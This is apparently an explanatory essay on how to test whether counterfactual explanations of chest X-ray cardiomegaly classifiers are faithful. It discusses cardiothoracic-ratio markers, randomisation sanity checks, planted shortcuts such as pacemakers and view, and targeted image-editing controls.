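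The six classifiers nonetheless ranked seven generators in almost the same order. Similarly, a segmenter may measure the size of a change in CTR unreliably but still show which of two changes is larger. That would help with the control experiments below, most of which compare changes measured in the same way.

### Whether the classifier required the change

Some generators do tend to draw wide hearts. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that edits chest X-rays according to a written prompt, and reports that cardiomegaly often appeared whatever the prompt was. If an explainer had this tendency, the CTR would rise in its explanations of almost any classifier.

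*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for explanations that don't depend on the classifier. The researcher replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have reflected the learned weights. Lago and colleagues describe this test as a check of fidelity.

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) reports that both of its heat-map methods passed two versions of this test on VGG19, a network that classifies photographs. One version randomised the layers in turn, starting from the output end, and the heat maps became less and less like the originals. The other retrained the network on random labels, and the heat maps looked completely different from the originals.

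Adapting the test to the Singla explainer takes more work, because the explainer has to be trained afresh for each classifier. The steps would be:

1. Randomise the weights of the DenseNet-121 classifier and score the same X-rays with it.
2. Train a new explainer on these scores, with the same losses and settings.
3. Redraw low-scoring images as high-scoring ones, and the reverse, then measure the CTR.
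4. Compare the changes with the published ones, a rise of 0.03 and a fall of 0.14.

A randomised network may give nearly every X-ray the same score, in which case the researcher could rank the scores and divide them into ten equal groups. The scores may still depend on something simple, such as overall brightness, which can differ between AP and PA views, so a small change in the CTR would not be alarming. But if the CTR rose by 0.03 for the randomised network too, we could learn little about the trained classifier from the published rise.

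Passing this test isn't enough, as the pacemaker example shows. If the classifier's weights were randomised, its scores would have little connection with pacemakers or heart size, so an explainer trained on them would probably leave the heart unchanged. The explainer would then pass because its explanation had changed, even though the wider heart in its explanation of the original pacemaker classifier was a by-product.

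Checking explanations against clinical measurements still requires a classifier whose reasoning the researcher already knows. Jin and colleagues used this approach to test heat maps of brain scans. They generated artificial tumours, round or irregular, and made the tumour's shape match the correct answer every time in one type of scan but less reliably in another. They could then check whether the heat maps highlighted the features that the network needed. Across this test and others on real scans, none of the 16 heat-map methods met their clinical requirements.

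Researchers could test the CTR in a similar way by planting a shortcut. They would print a small mark on most X-rays with cardiomegaly and on few others, train a classifier on them, and confirm that its score follows the mark even when the heart is narrow. A correct explanation would add the mark and leave the heart unchanged, so any rise in the CTR would show how much the explainer widens the heart when the classifier does not rely on heart size. The mark must occur together with wide hearts in the explainer's training data, as pacemakers do, or the test will be too easy.

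The opposite control is a model that calculates the CTR from a segmentation and converts it to a score. Lago and colleagues call the general approach a "white box" check. For this model, the explainer should change the heart or the chest, but should not add a pacemaker or blunt the recess. Running both controls would show how often the marker test is right.

The published marker results include no such controls. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a study of image classifiers, did include a random network, on the hypothesis that a counterfactual method should make no meaningful changes for it. The same control could easily be used with X-rays, although the effort of retraining the explainer may have discouraged people from trying it.

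Singla and colleagues have other evidence that the explainer changes places that matter to the classifier. They took real X-rays with positive decisions and ranked the pixels by how much they differed between the explainer's most negative and most positive images. They then painted out the top-ranked pixels in steps, filling the gaps from the surroundings, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. The score fell faster than when they used gradient-based saliency maps to choose the pixels. This result supports the explainer and comes from testing the classifier on images close to real X-rays. But it is evidence only about location, because painting out the border of the heart can also remove blood vessels or pacemaker wires, and it doesn't make the heart narrower.

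### Changing the heart and nothing else

Even if the classifier required every change in the image, it may not have responded to the heart's width, because the explainer may also have changed the heart's shape, the density of the lungs or the apparent view. Changing only the size of the heart and recording the score would test this more directly.

*Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* presents a generator that comes close to making suitable images. The method, Seg-CFT, redraws the heart or a lung so that it has a requested area. One segmenter guides the training and a separately trained one measures the results, which avoids the most obvious circularity.

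An earlier method used a network that estimated an organ's area without outlining it. Seg-CFT suggests that such a network could confuse the area of a lung with the average brightness of the lung and heart. The earlier method's images also showed changes outside the requested organ. This would be a serious flaw when testing a classifier, because the classifier might respond to the brightness.

| Training method | Error in requested heart area | Error in left lung area | Error in right lung area |
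|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Direct estimate of area | 11.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Seg-CFT | 8.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

Seg-CFT kept the lungs nearly unchanged, as intended, but the heart's area was off by an average of 8.5%. If the heart keeps its shape, that is an error of about 4% in width, or four pixels for a heart 106 pixels wide. The six-pixel narrowing in the earlier CTR example reduces the heart's area by 11%, only slightly more than the average error. Researchers should therefore plot the classifier score against the ratio they measure in each image rather than the size they requested.

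The Seg-CFT paper doesn't run its images through a disease classifier, so it doesn't show how enlarging the heart changes a cardiomegaly score. The classifiers that Sourget and colleagues trained would be good candidates, because they used PadChest, as Seg-CFT did, and the heat map for at least one patient marked a pacemaker. For each X-ray, the researcher could generate five or six heart sizes, including the original as a control. Going from the average normal heart in the Bangkok data to the average enlarged one would need about 57% more area. A second series could change a similar number of pixels in a lung, to check that the classifier doesn't respond the same way to any alteration.

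Suppose the full explanation raises a score from 0.1 to 0.9, and widening the heart by the same amount on its own raises it to 0.3. Heart size alone would then produce a quarter of the full increase. Putting the original heart back into the full explanation would show how much the other changes raise the score without it. The two results may not add up to the full increase, because features can reinforce or replace each other.

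This experiment would test heart size, not the ratio. A classifier that had learned the ratio should also give a lower score when the chest gets wider around an unchanged heart, but one that had learned only what a large heart looks like might not. Seg-CFT may blur this distinction because it treats the heart and lungs as independent once age and sex are known. On a frontal X-ray, a growing heart covers part of the lungs, so if the generator has to keep the visible lung area constant, it may push the chest wall outwards and lower the ratio.

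### Testing for shortcuts directly

Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut by changing it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists patient position among the features that classifiers used to detect COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues published a well-known study of shortcuts in these classifiers in 2021 and used CycleGAN to translate between normal and abnormal X-rays. Singla and colleagues drew on that work for their own CycleGAN comparison. Such a translation can suggest how the two groups of images differ, but researchers need a further experiment to show which differences the classifier uses.

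A classifier for heart disease may be relying on the patient's age. Jabbour, Fouhey and Kazerooni (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC of 0.96 and age with an AUC above 0.90. They then trained a classifier for congestive heart failure on data in which most patients with the disease were over 63. On data where that pattern no longer held, its AUC was only 0.66 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.77). A different training method raised it to 0.84. An explainer for a classifier like this could make patients look older, and because the CTR tends to rise with age, that change could also widen their hearts in the images.

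Singla and colleagues' pacemaker experiment is the only direct test of a shortcut in their classifier. Painting out the device changed the score by only 0.03 on average across 300 patients, so they concluded that pacemakers do not influence the decision.

That seems too strong for several reasons:

- An average of 0.03 could mean that 270 patients had no change and 30 had a change of 0.3. If the average includes the sign, rises and falls could also have cancelled.
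- Scores close to 1 have little room to move. A fall from 0.97 to 0.94 halves the odds, from about 32 to 1 to about 16 to 1.
- The object detector that located the pacemakers may have boxed only the case, leaving the wires in the image.
- Every patient already had a positive decision, and many probably had a visibly enlarged heart. A classifier that responds to either feature would keep its high score without the pacemaker.

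The result makes it unlikely that the classifier depends on pacemakers alone. The next step would be to add pacemakers to X-rays with normal hearts and report the share of patients whose score rises noticeably. Painting out an equally large patch elsewhere would show how much the painting itself changes the score.

The result also applies to only one classifier. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looked for suspicious behaviour in several medical classifiers, including one for cardiomegaly in CheXpert. It grouped images by the internal features that contributed most to the output, and found an unusual cluster of X-rays showing pacemakers, as well as internal features that focused on the device. This kind of search can find shortcuts that nobody has thought to test.

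Xing and colleagues tested a planted shortcut on a larger scale. They selected X-rays from the NIH collection to create ten settings in which the view predicted pleural effusion to different degrees. The share of images with an effusion went from 10% of AP and 18% of PA images at the weakest setting to 0.6% and 81% at the strongest. They trained DenseNet-121 effusion classifiers at each setting, used RadCF to redraw every test image in the other view, and counted how often the effusion decision changed.

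The share of changed decisions rose from 11% at the weakest setting to 47% at the strongest. As a control, they slightly flipped, shifted or recoloured the original images without changing the view, and the share of changed decisions stayed flat. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten settings. It declined as the bias grew, but someone with only one classifier would have nothing to compare it with, and an AUC in that range wouldn't look suspicious.

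RadCF doesn't always change the view alone. When RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier agreed with the original effusion status in 73% of cases, compared with 81% to 83% when RadCF changed the patient's sex or age. Some of the changed decisions may therefore reflect fluid that RadCF added or removed, which could explain part of the 11%. This is less likely to explain the rise to 47%, because the same generator produced the images at every setting. The comparison across classifiers with known biases is the most convincing part of the experiment, and the marker studies include no similar comparison.

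In a second experiment, the classifier used the shortcut less when its training data included images with the view changed. At the strongest bias, adding these images cut the share of changed decisions from 59% to 12%. Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another for the test. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to ignore how one generator draws the view while still using the view in real X-rays.

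RoentMod also reduced shortcuts by training a classifier on generated images, but found a slight "reverse" shortcut. Each generated image showed only one disease, so the classifier may have learned that one finding makes others less likely.

RadCF, by Xing and colleagues, makes a chosen change to an image and records the classifier's decision, whereas the Singla explainer shows what changes in the image when the decision changes. RadCF can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects, but its results are easier to interpret. The same audit would be very useful for the Singla classifier, which was trained on both AP and PA images.

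### Models that calculate the ratio

A model that measures the heart and chest and then applies a threshold to their ratio (the CTR) avoids much of this uncertainty, because the CTR affects its decision by design. It can still be wrong if the measurement is incorrect or the ratio is not a good enough sign of disease.

The answer to the second question depends on the reference. Chamveha and colleagues applied a limit of 0.5 to 6,004 X-rays from the NIH and CheXpert collections whose labels marked cardiomegaly as present or absent. The resulting decisions matched the labels for 67.1% of the NIH images and 69.8% of the CheXpert images. The limit was probably too low for these images because they were AP views.

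If a classifier matches such labels much better than the ratio does, it must be using something else as well. That could be legitimate, such as the shape of the heart or an adjustment for the view, or it could be a shortcut. Researchers can investigate this without generating images by grouping real X-rays of the same view with nearly the same CTR and checking whether the classifier still separates positive labels from negative ones. If it does, its score contains information beyond the ratio. They could then compare the high-scoring and low-scoring images in each group for differences in pacemakers, age and other possible shortcuts.

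Borderline hearts may be the most informative about a classifier's reasoning, because near the CTR limit a small difference in some other feature could easily decide the classifier's output. In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a radiologist measured four X-rays on which two networks had disagreed about cardiomegaly and judged all four to be borderline by the CTR, though four images can't establish much.

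### Odd explanations can be accurate

A marker can stay the same even when the explanation is accurate. For the pacemaker classifier in the example, the best explanation would add a pacemaker and leave the heart unchanged. The CTR would stay at 0.47, so the explanation would fail the marker test. An explainer that also drew a typical enlarged heart would pass, although its explanation of the classifier would be less accurate.

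Competing to produce the largest expected change in a marker could push research in the wrong direction, because developers would favour generators that have learned how diseases usually look. These generators are the most likely to hide a classifier's reliance on unusual features by producing images that show the typical signs of disease instead.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example from outside medicine. Its method often changed an image enough for one classifier to assign it to a new class, but not enough for an independent classifier to do the same. The main exception was a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, for which the independent classifier agreed on about 70% of the images. The researchers argue that the lower agreement for the other networks shouldn't count against the explanation method, because the images revealed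 that those networks changed their decisions for the wrong reasons, and that users should therefore trust those networks less.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility before fidelity, and involving doctors only after an explanation has passed both tests. This saves experts' time, and an explanation that makes no sense to a doctor is of little use during a consultation. But testing plausibility first could discard the explanations that a developer most needs to see. In Lago and colleagues' own example of a flawed classifier, the accurate heat map would fail the plausibility test. For checking a classifier, it seems better to test fidelity first and then treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning.

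### What an expected change can rule out

The marker test can still detect some failures. An explainer can sometimes change a decision by adding a pattern too faint to notice, and a clear change in the CTR shows that it did more than that. If the ratio moves the wrong way in most patients, something is wrong with the classifier, the explainer or the measurement. If decisions flip while the heart stays the same, even though the generator can redraw hearts, the classifier evidently doesn't need a change in heart width to change its decision.

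Seeing an expected change is weaker evidence that a classifier uses heart width if the change would often appear anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks a classifier is equally likely to use heart width or a shortcut. Suppose also that the change appears for 95% of classifiers that use heart width and for 60% of those that use a shortcut, because the explainer tends to draw wide hearts. Seeing the change then raises the probability that the classifier uses heart width from 50% to only 61%, while not seeing it lowers the probability to 11%, so with this explainer the test is much better at casting doubt on the use of heart width than at confirming it.

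If the explainer widened hearts for only 10% of shortcut classifiers, the same result would raise the probability to 90%. These percentages are invented, but testing classifiers with planted shortcuts could provide real ones. A modest set of such controls might therefore make the existing marker measurements fairly strong evidence.

Doctors' approval matters because they are unlikely to use an explanation that they can't relate to what they know, even if it is faithful. Markers such as the CTR also give developers and radiologists a shared way to discuss what an image shows.

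The table matches claims about a cardiomegaly classifier and its explanations with the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is wider in the altered image. | Blinded measurements by hand and a second, independent segmenter | The change disappears when people measure it. |
| The explanation depends on what the classifier has learned. | New explainers for classifiers with random weights or random training labels | The CTR changes about as much as before. |
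| The explainer widens the heart only when the classifier requires it. | Explainers for classifiers with a planted shortcut and for a model that calculates the CTR | The heart also widens for the shortcut classifiers. |
| Heart size affects the score. | Images in which only the heart changes, at several sizes | The score stays flat as the heart grows. |
| The classifier uses the ratio, not just heart size. | The same images, plus others in which only the chest width changes | The score doesn't fall when the chest widens. |
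| Pacemakers don't affect the decision. | Adding and removing pacemakers in patients with normal and enlarged hearts, with results for each patient | The score changes noticeably in a substantial share of patients. |
| The decisions don't depend on any shortcut. | Tests of every suspected shortcut, a search for unsuspected ones, and good accuracy on X-rays where the usual correlations don't hold; even these can't prove it | Any one shortcut changes decisions. |
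| Doctors find the explanation plausible. | Expected marker changes and ratings from clinicians | Clinicians notice irrelevant changes. |
| The explanation helps doctors to catch errors. | A reader study that includes wrong and shortcut-driven predictions | Readers accept as many wrong predictions as they do without it. |
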